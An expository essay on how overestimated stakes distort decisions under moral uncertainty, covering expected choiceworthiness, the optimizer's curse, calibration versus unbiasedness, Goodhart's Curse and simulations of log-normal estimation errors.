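# Overestimated stakes and the optimizer's curse across value hypotheses

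## Value hypotheses, their stakes and the optimizer's curse

An agent may be unsure what it ought to value as well as what its actions will bring about. A common rule has the agent list the candidate accounts of value, give each a probability, estimate how much is at stake if each is true, and pick the action with the highest weighted total. The stakes can't be measured precisely, and the accounts with the most influence tend to be those whose stakes the agent has overestimated. Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

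The rule comes from moral philosophy. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call it maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to a given moral theory. Researchers have applied the same structure to artificial agents. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 an agent with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, according to LessWrong's *value learning* page. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, expressed a learning agent's reward as a sum of the scores that different moral theories assign, each multiplied by the agent's degree of belief in the theory. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a pipeline that elicits people's ethical preferences, infers reward functions from them and combines the functions, using the share of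 people who favor a theory as its probability.

### The mixture

Call each candidate account of what the agent should value a value hypothesis, and represent hypothesis i by a utility function uᵢ over outcomes, with uᵢ(a) for the utility of what action a brings about. Utility functions have no natural size, so the agent rescales each one to run from 0, for the worst available option under that hypothesis, to 1, for the best. Rescaling throws away the information about how much the choice matters, and the agent puts it back with a separate number. The stake sᵢ is the distance between the best and worst options if hypothesis i is true, in a unit that all the hypotheses share. (Philosophers dispute whether such a unit exists.) The agent does not know sᵢ and works with a noisy figure for it, the stakes estimate ŝᵢ. Writing pᵢ for the agent's credence in hypothesis i, with the credences summing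 to 1, the agent maximizes the mixture

U(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ ŝᵢ uᵢ(a).

The weight of hypothesis i is the product wᵢ = pᵢ ŝᵢ. Credence and estimated stakes enter the sum only through this product, so multiplying the stakes estimate by ten changes the weight as much as multiplying the credence by ten. Ecoffet and Lehman call the sum "scale-sensitive" for this reason. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the theory with the smaller unit gets undue weight because its numbers are larger.

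Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, work through a case with two hypotheses. A firefighting robot stands in a burning building between two rooms and has time to attend to only one. The right-hand room holds a collapsed person. The left-hand room has four registered residents, and the robot puts a 50% chance on their being at home, so entering it saves two people in expectation. A utilitarian theory scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A deontological theory, on which the robot has an absolute duty to the person in immediate danger, scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Put into the notation above, the case looks like this:

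| | Utilitarian hypothesis | Deontological hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Stakes estimate | 1 | 9,000 |
| Weight | 0.99 | 90 |
| Utility of the left room | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of the right room | 0 | 1 |

The left room scores 0.99 in the mixture and the right room scores 90, so the robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favors going left. When two hypotheses favor opposite choices, the less credible one determines the decision if the ratio of the stakes exceeds the ratio of the credences, which here is 99 to 1.

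Szabo and colleagues call this outcome fanaticism and take it as a reason to replace the sum. Their objection would stand even if 9,000 were exactly right. An agent that accepts the sum has a different problem, because 9,000 isn't a measurement of anything. Szabo and colleagues describe the deontological scores as a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation, base them on the numbers in earlier examples, and leave open how to elicit them.

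The case for using the sum rests on examples in which ignoring the stakes looks reckless. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone with 51% credence in a theory on which option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which option A is gravely wrong. Following the most credible theory means choosing A, but B can have the higher sum. A compromise that is best under neither hypothesis can also have the highest sum. In another of their examples, Susan splits her credence evenly over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. If "slightly wrong" is 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1 and both hypotheses have a stake of 1, then A and C score 0.5 each and B scores 0.9.

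MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that it makes sense to weight moral claims by their probability even if moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily. They give the example of the thousandth digit of π, which is also a matter of necessity. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7. This argument supports using credences, but it doesn't make the stakes easier to estimate.

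### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied its size. In their model, a decision maker compares n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, which is the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would give. Its estimate Vᵢ comes from a study that might cost $50,000. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that Vᵢ would average to μᵢ if the study were repeated many times with the true values fixed. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, and the expected disappointment is the average amount by which that estimate exceeds the option's true value.

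Suppose three options all have a true value of exactly 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option will be disappointed by an average of 0.85 standard errors, even though each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly: it is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of around 2 for thirty.

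The result does not depend on normal errors or on equal true values. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ.

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds μⱼ, and the right one because no estimate exceeds Vₖ. Over many repetitions of the study, option j stays the same and its estimate is unbiased, so Vⱼ − μⱼ averages to zero and Vₖ − μₖ must average to zero or more. Option k changes between repetitions, favoring options whose estimates happen to be too high.

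Equal true values are the worst case for disappointment. Smith and Winkler also placed the three true values at equal distances from one another, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard error of 1. An error in their simulation spoiled the published numbers for this case, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced them:

| Gap Δ between neighboring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
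|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 article gave 0.22 for a gap of 1.0 and 0.05 for a gap of 2.0. These figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes, and readers who rely on them will think the curse fades much faster than it does as the gap widens. Even when neighboring options are one standard error apart, more than half of the original disappointment remains.

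Errors that the estimates share do less harm. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal true value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks a high one. If the two errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is equally often high and low, and the expected disappointment is zero. Likewise, an error that inflates every stakes estimate in the mixture by the same factor multiplies U by a constant and doesn't change the agent's choice, so the trouble comes from errors particular to one hypothesis.

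Disappointment can also follow a good decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a poor choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, formally separates the overestimate from regret. The overestimate is the difference between the selected treatment's estimate and its true mean. Regret is the loss from selecting the wrong treatment, and it depends only on which treatment the experimenter selects. In the top row of the table above, where the gap is zero, all three options are equally good, so there is no regret even though disappointment is at its largest.

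Choices get worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking thirty interventions whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. When every estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 50, the evaluator typically overestimated the top intervention by about 50 lives, but picking it was still the right policy. Then titotal made half of the interventions "speculative", with the same average effect but errors four times as large. A speculative intervention now ranked first 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and an evaluator who ignored the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives. These figures depend on the chosen settings and would change if speculative interventions also varied more in their true effects. Still, the case with unequal errors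 is probably closer to that of value hypotheses, because people understand the stakes of some moral views far better than those of others.

### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

The proof above assumed that the estimates are unbiased, which guarantees less than it seems to. An estimate ŝ of a stake s is unbiased if it averages to the true value when the true value is held fixed, so that E[ŝ | s] = s. It is calibrated if it equals the average true value among all the cases that receive that estimate, so that E[s | ŝ] = ŝ. The two conditions look alike but differ whenever the estimates are noisy.

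Suppose the true stakes in a large pool of value hypotheses are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and each estimate adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The estimates are unbiased, so they average 14 for hypotheses whose true stake is 14. But among hypotheses estimated at 14, the true stakes average only 12. True stakes near 12 are much more common in the pool than true stakes near 16, so an estimate of 14 more often comes from a moderate stake with an upward error than from a very high stake with a downward one.

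An agent could report 12 whenever the raw figure is 14, and adjust every other figure correspondingly. Its estimates would then be calibrated but no longer unbiased, because hypotheses with a true stake of 14 would be reported as 12 on average. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, derive the same symmetry for effect sizes in medical research. The raw estimate is right on average given the truth but wrong on average given the data, and for the adjusted estimate "it is the other way around".

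A noisy estimate ŝ of s cannot be both unbiased and calibrated. If ŝ is unbiased, then E[ŝs] = E[s²]. If it is calibrated, then E[ŝs] = E[ŝ²]. Substituting both into the expected squared error, E[ŝ²] − 2E[ŝs] + E[s²], gives zero, so the estimate would never err. An agent with imperfect information therefore has to choose between an unbiased estimate and a calibrated one.

An agent that is about to maximize something needs calibrated estimates, because the optimizer's curse affects unbiased estimates but not calibrated ones. Suppose each estimate equals the average true stake given everything the agent has seen when it chooses, including its estimates for the rival hypotheses. The winning hypothesis's estimate is then still right on average, because the estimates alone determine the winner, so learning which hypothesis won adds no information. (If the hypotheses' stakes and errors are independent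 of one another, calibrating each estimate on its own is enough.) Unbiased estimates lack this guarantee because they are right on average only over all repetitions, including the many in which the hypothesis did not win. Smith and Winkler call this point "proper conditioning", and their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which turns unbiased estimates into calibrated ones.

van Zwet and Cator prove a sharper version for normal distributions. As one looks only at larger and larger estimates, the average overstatement in the raw figures keeps growing, while the error in the adjusted figures vanishes. Their proof takes the prior to be correct. Calibration also does not make the agent well informed: it can still back the wrong hypothesis, only without expecting more from it than it will deliver on average.

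### From the winner's curse to Goodhart's Curse

The earliest well-known case is the winner's curse in auctions, the tendency of the winning bidder to have overestimated what the item is worth. EconPort's *Winner's Curse* page explains that even when all bidders have unbiased estimates, a bidder usually wins only when their estimate is the highest, so one who does not allow for this can lose money. People in the oil industry noticed the problem early; Smith and Winkler's reference list includes a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*.

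*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives figures from oil lease sales and classroom auctions. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The gap shows how widely the bids diverged, but it does not by itself show that the winners overpaid. Classroom auctions give clearer evidence of overpayment because the experimenter knows the true value. When students bid on a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four still made some profit, as one would expect if the largest error grows with the number of bidders.

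In the optimizer's curse, a single decision maker selects among many options instead of competing with many bidders. Gelman reports that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached a similar result in a 2007 paper on decision trees, where an analyst who picks the better-looking branch at each point overestimates the value of the whole tree.

A later, more general version of the idea starts from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually paraphrased as saying that when people make a measure a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this can happen. The relevant one here is regressional Goodhart, the shortfall that arises because selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error in the proxy. In the paper's simplest model, the proxy M equals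 the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so a very high M usually reflects both a high G and a high noise term. The other kinds are extremal (the proxy and the goal diverge in unusual conditions), causal (intervening on the proxy breaks its link to the goal) and adversarial (other agents exploit the proxy).

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided". An inexact proxy will indeed always lead to some wrong choices, but the predictable excess of the proxy M over the goal G can be removed if the distributions of G and the noise are known. The excess arises in their model because M is unbiased without being calibrated, and someone who knew those distributions could compute the average G for each M and use that instead.

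Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* page applies it to a powerful AI system that maximizes a learned utility function U in place of the human values V its designers intended. Even if U is an unbiased estimate of V at each point, a search for very high U tends to select points where U overestimates V, and a wider search finds more of them. The page illustrates the danger of uneven noise with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, estimated with a standard error of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, estimated with a standard error of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad ones about nine times in ten.

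Yudkowsky doubts that uncertainty about values solves the problem, because the same search would favor any place where the system understates its own uncertainty. He has similar doubts about priors that contain mistakes. He also acknowledges that nobody has convincingly stated exactly when the curse applies, and he credits Garrabrant with a counterexample to the most pessimistic reading of it. When the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best available strategy, even though its value on the goal falls short of its proxy value.

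The mixture fits this pattern, with the sum computed from the estimates ŝᵢ as the proxy and the same sum computed from the true stakes sᵢ as the goal. If the credences are the same in both, the proxy exceeds the goal for an action a by

Σᵢ pᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ) uᵢ(a),

which is largest for actions that do well under the hypotheses whose stakes the agent has overestimated.

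## How an overestimated stake decides the choice

An error in a stake enters the mixture at the start, and the agent's later steps don't correct it. If the agent estimates one hypothesis's stake at ten times its true value, that hypothesis gets ten times the weight it should, and every action the hypothesis favors gets a higher total. The error also makes that hypothesis more likely to have the largest weight.

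Although the agent chooses among actions, the selection takes place among hypotheses. The mixture has one independent stakes error per hypothesis, because an ŝ₁ that is too high raises the estimated value of every action that does well under hypothesis 1. An agent with four hypotheses and a million possible actions has therefore made four stakes errors. In Smith and Winkler's model, each option has its own error, so the expected disappointment grows with the number of options.

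This limits how much the mixture can overrate an action. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the error is largest for an action that scores 1 under every hypothesis with an overestimated stake and 0 under the rest. Considering more actions may bring the agent closer to that maximum error but can't increase it. If the agent also misjudges the utilities uᵢ(a), each action has its own errors, and a wider search finds larger ones. Arbital's page on Goodhart's Curse describes this situation.

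### Dividing resources between hypotheses

How much one bad estimate changes the agent's behavior depends on how utility changes with resources. Suppose the agent divides a budget, with a share xᵢ going to the projects that are best under hypothesis i, and no project helps or harms the others. If utilities are linear (uᵢ = xᵢ), the mixture is Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Moving money from a hypothesis with a smaller weight to one with a larger weight always raises this sum, so the projects of the hypothesis with the largest weight get the whole budget, even if that weight is larger by only 1%. A choice between two discrete options, like the firefighting robot's choice of room, is also all-or-nothing.

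Diminishing returns lead the agent to split the budget. Let uᵢ = √xᵢ, so that the first tenth of the budget takes a hypothesis about a third of the way to its best outcome. At the best division, an extra dollar must add the same amount to the mixture wherever it goes, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving money. Spent on hypothesis i, the dollar adds an amount proportional to wᵢ/(2√xᵢ). So √xᵢ must be proportional to wᵢ, and because the shares sum to 1,

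xᵢ = wᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ².

Every hypothesis now gets something, but squaring the weights exaggerates the differences between them. Take four hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.25 and a true stake of 1:

| Hypothesis | True stake | Stakes estimate | Weight | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01% |

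The agent expects a total of 2.5, but its division yields 0.30 under the true stakes. Equal shares, the best division given the true stakes, would have yielded 0.50. The agent barely improves on giving everything to one hypothesis, which yields 0.25.

With linear utilities, the agent would give hypothesis 1 the whole budget, expecting 2.5 and getting 0.25. This mistake would do no harm, because the true stakes are equal and any other division would also yield 0.25. With square-root utilities, the agent hedges slightly but still gets 40% less than it could have.

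For square-root utilities, the agent gets a fraction of the best possible total equal to the cosine of the angle between the vector of estimated weights and the vector of true weights. In the example, this is 0.60. The cosine is the same whichever vector is the true one, so ignoring a real difference in stakes can lose as large a share of the total as believing in an imaginary one. If the stakes really were 10, 1, 1 and 0.1 and the agent treated them as equal, it would get 1.51 out of a possible 2.53, which is again 60%.

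Errors in stakes estimates can't affect a rule that ignores stakes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss such a rule in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should split the money in proportion to her credences. In the example above, this rule gives the best division, but it would still give each hypothesis a quarter of the budget if the first one's stake really were 10. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the rule "objectionably insensitive to the stakes" and note that it gives no guidance when the options are discrete, as in a trolley problem. They develop a bargaining procedure between theories to replace it.

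The square root is one case of uᵢ = xᵢᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, where the shares are proportional to wᵢ raised to the power 1/(1 − a). When a is 0.9, returns are almost linear, and a tenfold overestimate multiplies a hypothesis's share, relative to the others, by ten billion. When a is 0.1, returns diminish very fast, but the factor is still about 13, which is larger than the error itself.

### Errors of a factor of ten or more

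The estimates in the example were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Multiplicative errors like these are probably more realistic for stakes than normal errors of a fixed size, because a stake can't be negative and an estimate of it may come from multiplying several uncertain quantities. A standard model is ŝ = s × 10^ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. About 68% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of ten of the true stake if σ is 1, or within a factor of a hundred if σ is 2.

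An error of this kind is as likely to make the estimate ten times too high as ten times too low. That sounds neutral, but 10 and 0.1 average 5.05, well above 1. In general the average estimate exceeds the true stake by a factor of

exp((σ ln 10)² / 2),

which is about 14 for σ = 1 and about 40,000 for σ = 2. Selection plays no part in this bias, which would affect an agent with a single hypothesis. It comes from rare, enormous overestimates: at σ = 2, only about one estimate in a hundred is above the average. The median estimate is exactly right.

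If all the hypotheses have the same σ, this inflation is the same for each of them on average, but it can still favor a moral view that the agent has split into many variants. Suppose the variants all recommend the same actions, and the agent divides the view's credence among them and estimates each one's stake independently. The view's total weight then depends on the average of many error factors, which approaches 14 for σ = 1 as the number of variants grows. An undivided view with the same credence and true stake has a single error factor with a median of 1, so the divided view will usually outweigh it.

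Selection has a separate effect. Suppose the hypotheses all have the same credence and the same true stake, so that the one with the largest error gets the largest weight. The median factor by which the agent overestimates the winner's stake is then as follows:

| Number of hypotheses | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 290 | 80,000 |

When σ is 2, an agent could remove the bias in the average by dividing every estimate by 40,000. The estimates would then be unbiased in the strict sense, but about 99% of them would be too low. The highest of ten such estimates would typically be about 40 times too low. Its average would still be too high, as follows from the general proof of the optimizer's curse, because the highest estimate would occasionally be thousands of times too large.

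Errors of this size could also change the firefighting robot's decision. Szabo and colleagues' numbers imply a deontological stake of 9,000, which would have to be about 90 times too high for the sum to favor a different choice once the stake was corrected. With σ = 2, an estimate is too high by at least that much about one time in six, before any selection.

### When some stakes are harder to estimate

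An agent that is equally unsure about all its hypotheses is equally likely to overestimate any of them by a large amount. When the errors are unequal, the agent can do worse than if it chose at random. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, five actions are worth $10 and have small estimation errors, while five are worth −$20 and have large ones. The highest estimate averages about $99, but the action chosen loses about $17 on average. A random choice would lose only $5 on average.

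Stakes can't be negative, but the same thing happens with multiplicative errors. Suppose five hypotheses each have a true stake of 10 and errors of a tenth of an order of magnitude, and another five each have a true stake of 1 and errors of two orders of magnitude. If all ten have equal credence, one of the hypotheses with a true stake of 1 gets the largest weight about four times in five.

Noise does harm even when the noisy group is no worse to begin with. In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) compare options that a decision maker accepts when a noisy assessment exceeds a threshold. If the fraction accepted stays the same, options chosen with less noise are at least as likely to have a true value above any given level. Noise alone can therefore make average gains from a treatment differ between two groups of people, even when the populations they come from have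 identical gains. In the cases they discuss where noise helps, the shape of the error distribution also changes. *Decision System Engineering* adds that a selector that ignores the groups will under-represent the one with less noisy estimates. An agent that ranks well-understood and speculative hypotheses by weight alone ignores the groups in this way, so it will under-represent the well-understood ones.

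Another simulation by titotal shows how large these effects become when errors span orders of magnitude. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) models a researcher who ranks threats by their probability of wiping out humanity. The errors are in probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for stakes estimates with errors of the same form.

Each simulation run begins with 100 threats whose true probabilities come from a power law with a minimum of one in ten million. The number of threats above a given probability falls tenfold when that probability rises tenfold. The researcher's estimate for each threat is its true probability multiplied by a log-symmetric error with σ = 2, capped at 100%. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate. In one run, the chosen threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.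 Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the chosen threat was 60,000-fold.

A hundred equally probable threats would give an overestimate of about 80,000-fold, as in the table above, so the differences between the true probabilities hardly reduce the overestimate at these settings. It was about 1,000-fold for ten threats and about a million-fold for a thousand. Each additional order of magnitude in σ multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. When titotal made the researcher underestimate every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still more than ten times too high.

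Another version of the simulation had 50 "grounded" threats with σ = 1 and 50 "speculative" ones with σ = 2, all drawn from the same distribution of true probabilities. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Noise alone explains most of the apparent gap, which would still be about 160-fold if all the threats were equally probable. titotal compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI poses 100 times the existential risk of nuclear war. Someone who agreed with Ord's figures but thought the AI estimate was much less certain might reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater risk.

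The replies to the post mostly criticize the settings. The commenter dan.pandori pointed out that the true probabilities span only about two orders of magnitude while the errors span about eight, and argued that this choice fully explains the result. titotal responded by lowering the power-law exponent to 1.5, which spread the true probabilities over seven orders of magnitude in an example run, and lowering σ to 1.5. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. titotal also cited surveys in which the highest and lowest answers to a single question differed by eleven orders of magnitude. Such disagreement is evidence of error, because each question has only one right answer, but it doesn't show how much the true probabilities differ between threats. As dan.pandori also observed, combining many people's estimates reduces the noise, but it doesn't reduce errors that the estimates share.

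Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out evidence. Its power law assumes that almost no threats are very probable, and its researcher never updates. If errors were as large and independent as the model assumes, different groups should put different threats at the top of their lists, yet AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics recur. In titotal's view, the groups share errors because they influenced one another. Jack_S replied that many people came to worry about AI separately and on the merits of the arguments, often before anyone ranked or quantified risks. The simulation can't settle this dispute because it doesn't model where the errors come from. The same question applies to value hypotheses, since philosophers who agree that a theory has very high stakes may each have reasons to think so, or may all have read the same few books.

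A third commenter, Jim Buhler, asked what justifies discounting a surprising estimate. Someone who has seen many global health programs knows that few are extraordinarily effective, so they can discount a claim that a new one is. Buhler doubted that anyone has comparable background knowledge across causes as different as global health and human extinction. The simulated researcher's estimates are too high relative to a distribution that titotal supplied, but no one supplies such a distribution to an agent comparing very different accounts of value.

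### Disappointment without a worse choice

*Valuing Winners* shows that the winner's overestimate (its estimate minus its own true value) equals its estimate minus the best option's true value, plus the regret from a wrong choice. For Yudkowsky's ten actions, the overestimate averages $116. The winning estimate exceeds the best action's true value by an average of $89, and the average regret is $27. With four equal true stakes and linear utilities, the regret is zero and the whole overestimate of 2.25 is disappointment.

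When the hypotheses have equal credences, equally noisy estimates and the same prior, a correction for the optimizer's curse lowers high estimates by a common rule that preserves their order. The same hypothesis still has the largest weight, so an agent with linear utilities acts as before. In a comment on titotal's post, MaxReith similarly pointed out that picking the highest estimate remains the best policy in the basic simulation, even though that estimate may be thousands of times too high. When some threats are grounded and others are speculative, it can be better to pick the top grounded one.

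Correcting the stakes estimates can also change the order of the hypotheses when their credences are unequal. Suppose hypothesis A has a credence of 0.5 and a stakes estimate of 10, and hypothesis B has a credence of 0.1 and a stakes estimate of 100. Their weights are 5 and 10, so B leads. Suppose the right correction moves each estimate halfway to 1 on a log scale, which turns 10 into 3.2 and 100 into 10. The weights become 1.6 and 1.0, so A leads. The correction changes only the stakes estimates, so a hypothesis that leads because of a very high estimate can fall behind, even if the agent is equally unsure about both stakes.

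The agent can still make mistakes even where the ranking needs no correction. If one hypothesis truly has ten times the weight of another, and log-symmetric errors with σ = 1 affect both stakes estimates, the agent will rank them in the wrong order 24% of the time, rising to 36% for σ = 2. When the two estimates are equally noisy, only better information about the stakes can reduce that risk.

An inflated total can also do harm later if the agent compares it with something outside the mixture. *Valuing Winners* describes a company that tests new designs against a well-tuned existing one. The company needs to know which design is best and whether the improvement is worth the cost of switching. If the winner's estimate is inflated, the company may pay for a change that isn't worth making. The overvalued decision trees in Gelman's post, *The optimizer’s curse*, cause the same problem if the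 analyst compares a whole tree with another course of action. An agent with a mixture might make such a comparison when deciding whether to act now or pay for further study of the hypotheses.

Compromises depend on the size of the weights as well as on their order. In the chimpanzee example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Susan's compromise, option B, is worth 0.9 against 0.5 for either alternative when both true stakes are 1. She will choose B as long as neither weight is more than nine times the other. In general, a compromise that scores c under both hypotheses survives until the ratio of the weights exceeds c/(1 − c). The chance that independent log-symmetric errors push the ratio past that limit is easy to calculate:

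| Score of the compromise | Largest ratio of weights it survives | Chance of losing it, σ = 1 | Chance of losing it, σ = 2 | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 90% | 95% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 74% | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 16% | 48% | 0.49 |

The agent almost never chooses a weak compromise, but it loses little by passing one over. It usually chooses a nearly perfect compromise even when its estimates are off by an order of magnitude. Of these three, a compromise like Susan's leads to the largest average loss for an agent with σ = 1, because it is worth choosing but the agent can easily miss it.

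Commenters on titotal's post argued over a related question, whether the optimizer's curse is itself a reason to spread resources over several causes. David T thought it obviously was, since the apparent top cause is probably the one with the largest error. In reply, simon said that with independent errors of the same size, the best-looking option is still the most likely to be best, so an agent that maximizes expected value should put everything into it. MaxReith thought the answer depended on returns. Spreading out gains nothing in expectation if each additional person working on a cause contributes as much as the last, but it helps if each contributes less. This matches the contrast between linear and square-root utilities. A further reason to spread out, suggested by simon, doesn't depend on returns. If other people know what a funder is maximizing, they may give it biased estimates,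 and a funder that backs several good options is less exposed to them.

When returns diminish, a correction can improve the outcome even if it doesn't change the order of the hypotheses. In the four-hypothesis example with square-root utilities, halving each estimate's distance from 1 on a log scale changes the estimates from 10, 1, 1 and 0.1 to 3.2, 1, 1 and 0.32. Hypothesis 1 still ranks first, but its share of the budget falls from 98% to 83%, and the true value of the division rises from 0.30 to 0.39.

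## Errors in scale compared with errors in probability

An agent can misjudge its credences as well as its stakes. Suppose the agent's evidence supports a credence of qᵢ in hypothesis i (call this the true credence), but the agent uses pᵢ. It gives the hypothesis a weight of pᵢŝᵢ when the right weight is qᵢsᵢ. On a log scale, the two errors add:

log(pᵢŝᵢ / qᵢsᵢ) = log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + log(ŝᵢ / sᵢ).

Equal proportional errors in the two therefore do equal harm, and a tenfold overestimate of one cancels a tenfold underestimate of the other.

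If the errors in stakes and credences are independent, the larger one accounts for most of the error in the weights. When stakes estimates have errors of two orders of magnitude and credences have errors of half an order, the weights have errors of √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06 orders. Perfect credences would only reduce this to 2.

### Limits on errors in credence

A credence can't exceed 1, so an agent can overestimate a true credence of q by a factor of at most 1/q. If a hypothesis has a true credence of 0.2, overestimating that credence can increase the hypothesis's weight at most fivefold. Stakes estimates have no such ceiling, and overestimating the stakes by two orders of magnitude increases the weight a hundredfold.

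Credences must also sum to 1, so an agent that gives one hypothesis too much credence has to give others too little. An agent can raise a stakes estimate without lowering any other. Take five hypotheses, each with a true credence of 0.2 and a true stake of 1, and suppose the agent makes an error about the first:

| Error about hypothesis 1 | Its weight | Weight of each rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
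| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Credence of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Credence of 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 96 |
| Stakes estimate of 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 |

The fivefold limit applies to the hypothesis's own weight. Its lead over its rivals can grow by more, because they lose the credence it gains. But to increase that lead as much as a hundredfold error in the stake does, the agent would have to be about 96% confident in a hypothesis that warrants 20% credence. Errors in credence also can't raise the estimated value of any action above the largest stake, which is 1 here. With the error in the stake, the agent expects at least 20 from the action that is best under hypothesis 1.

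The probabilities of success and failure must add up to 100%, so an agent can detect some errors in them without knowing the right answers. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) applied this kind of check to 16 language models, asking each for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. In 60 scenarios with no stated base rate, the two answers exceeded 100% by an average of 4 to 17 percentage points for 14 models and averaged less than 100% for the other two. Cho and Koshiyama interpret an excess as optimism, although the sum alone doesn't show which answer was too high. When a scenario stated the base rate, every model reported it correctly.

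Checking that credences sum to 1 misses errors that leave the sum intact, such as wrongly assigning 0.96 to one hypothesis and 0.01 to each of its four rivals. Stakes estimates have no required total, so they cannot be checked even in this limited way.

Evidence can also correct a credence. If an observation is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, the agent should multiply the odds between them by ten, and enough observations can outweigh a bad starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks what evidence could favor one of two theories that rank all actions and outcomes alike and differ only in scale. The answer is unclear, so an initial error in scale may never shrink.

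### Tiny credences

The limits on credence errors matter less as credences get smaller. A hypothesis with a true credence of 10⁻¹⁶ can be overestimated by a factor of up to 10¹⁶. Raising its credence to 10⁻¹², a ten-thousandfold error, lowers the total credence of its rivals by only about a trillionth, so the requirement that credences sum to 1 provides almost no protection against such errors.

An error in a small credence can even cause an error in a stake. Suppose the agent should be certain that a hypothesis has a stake of 1, but gives a 1% chance to a version with a stake of 10,000. Its average for the stake is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101, so an error of one percentage point has led it to overestimate the stake about a hundredfold.

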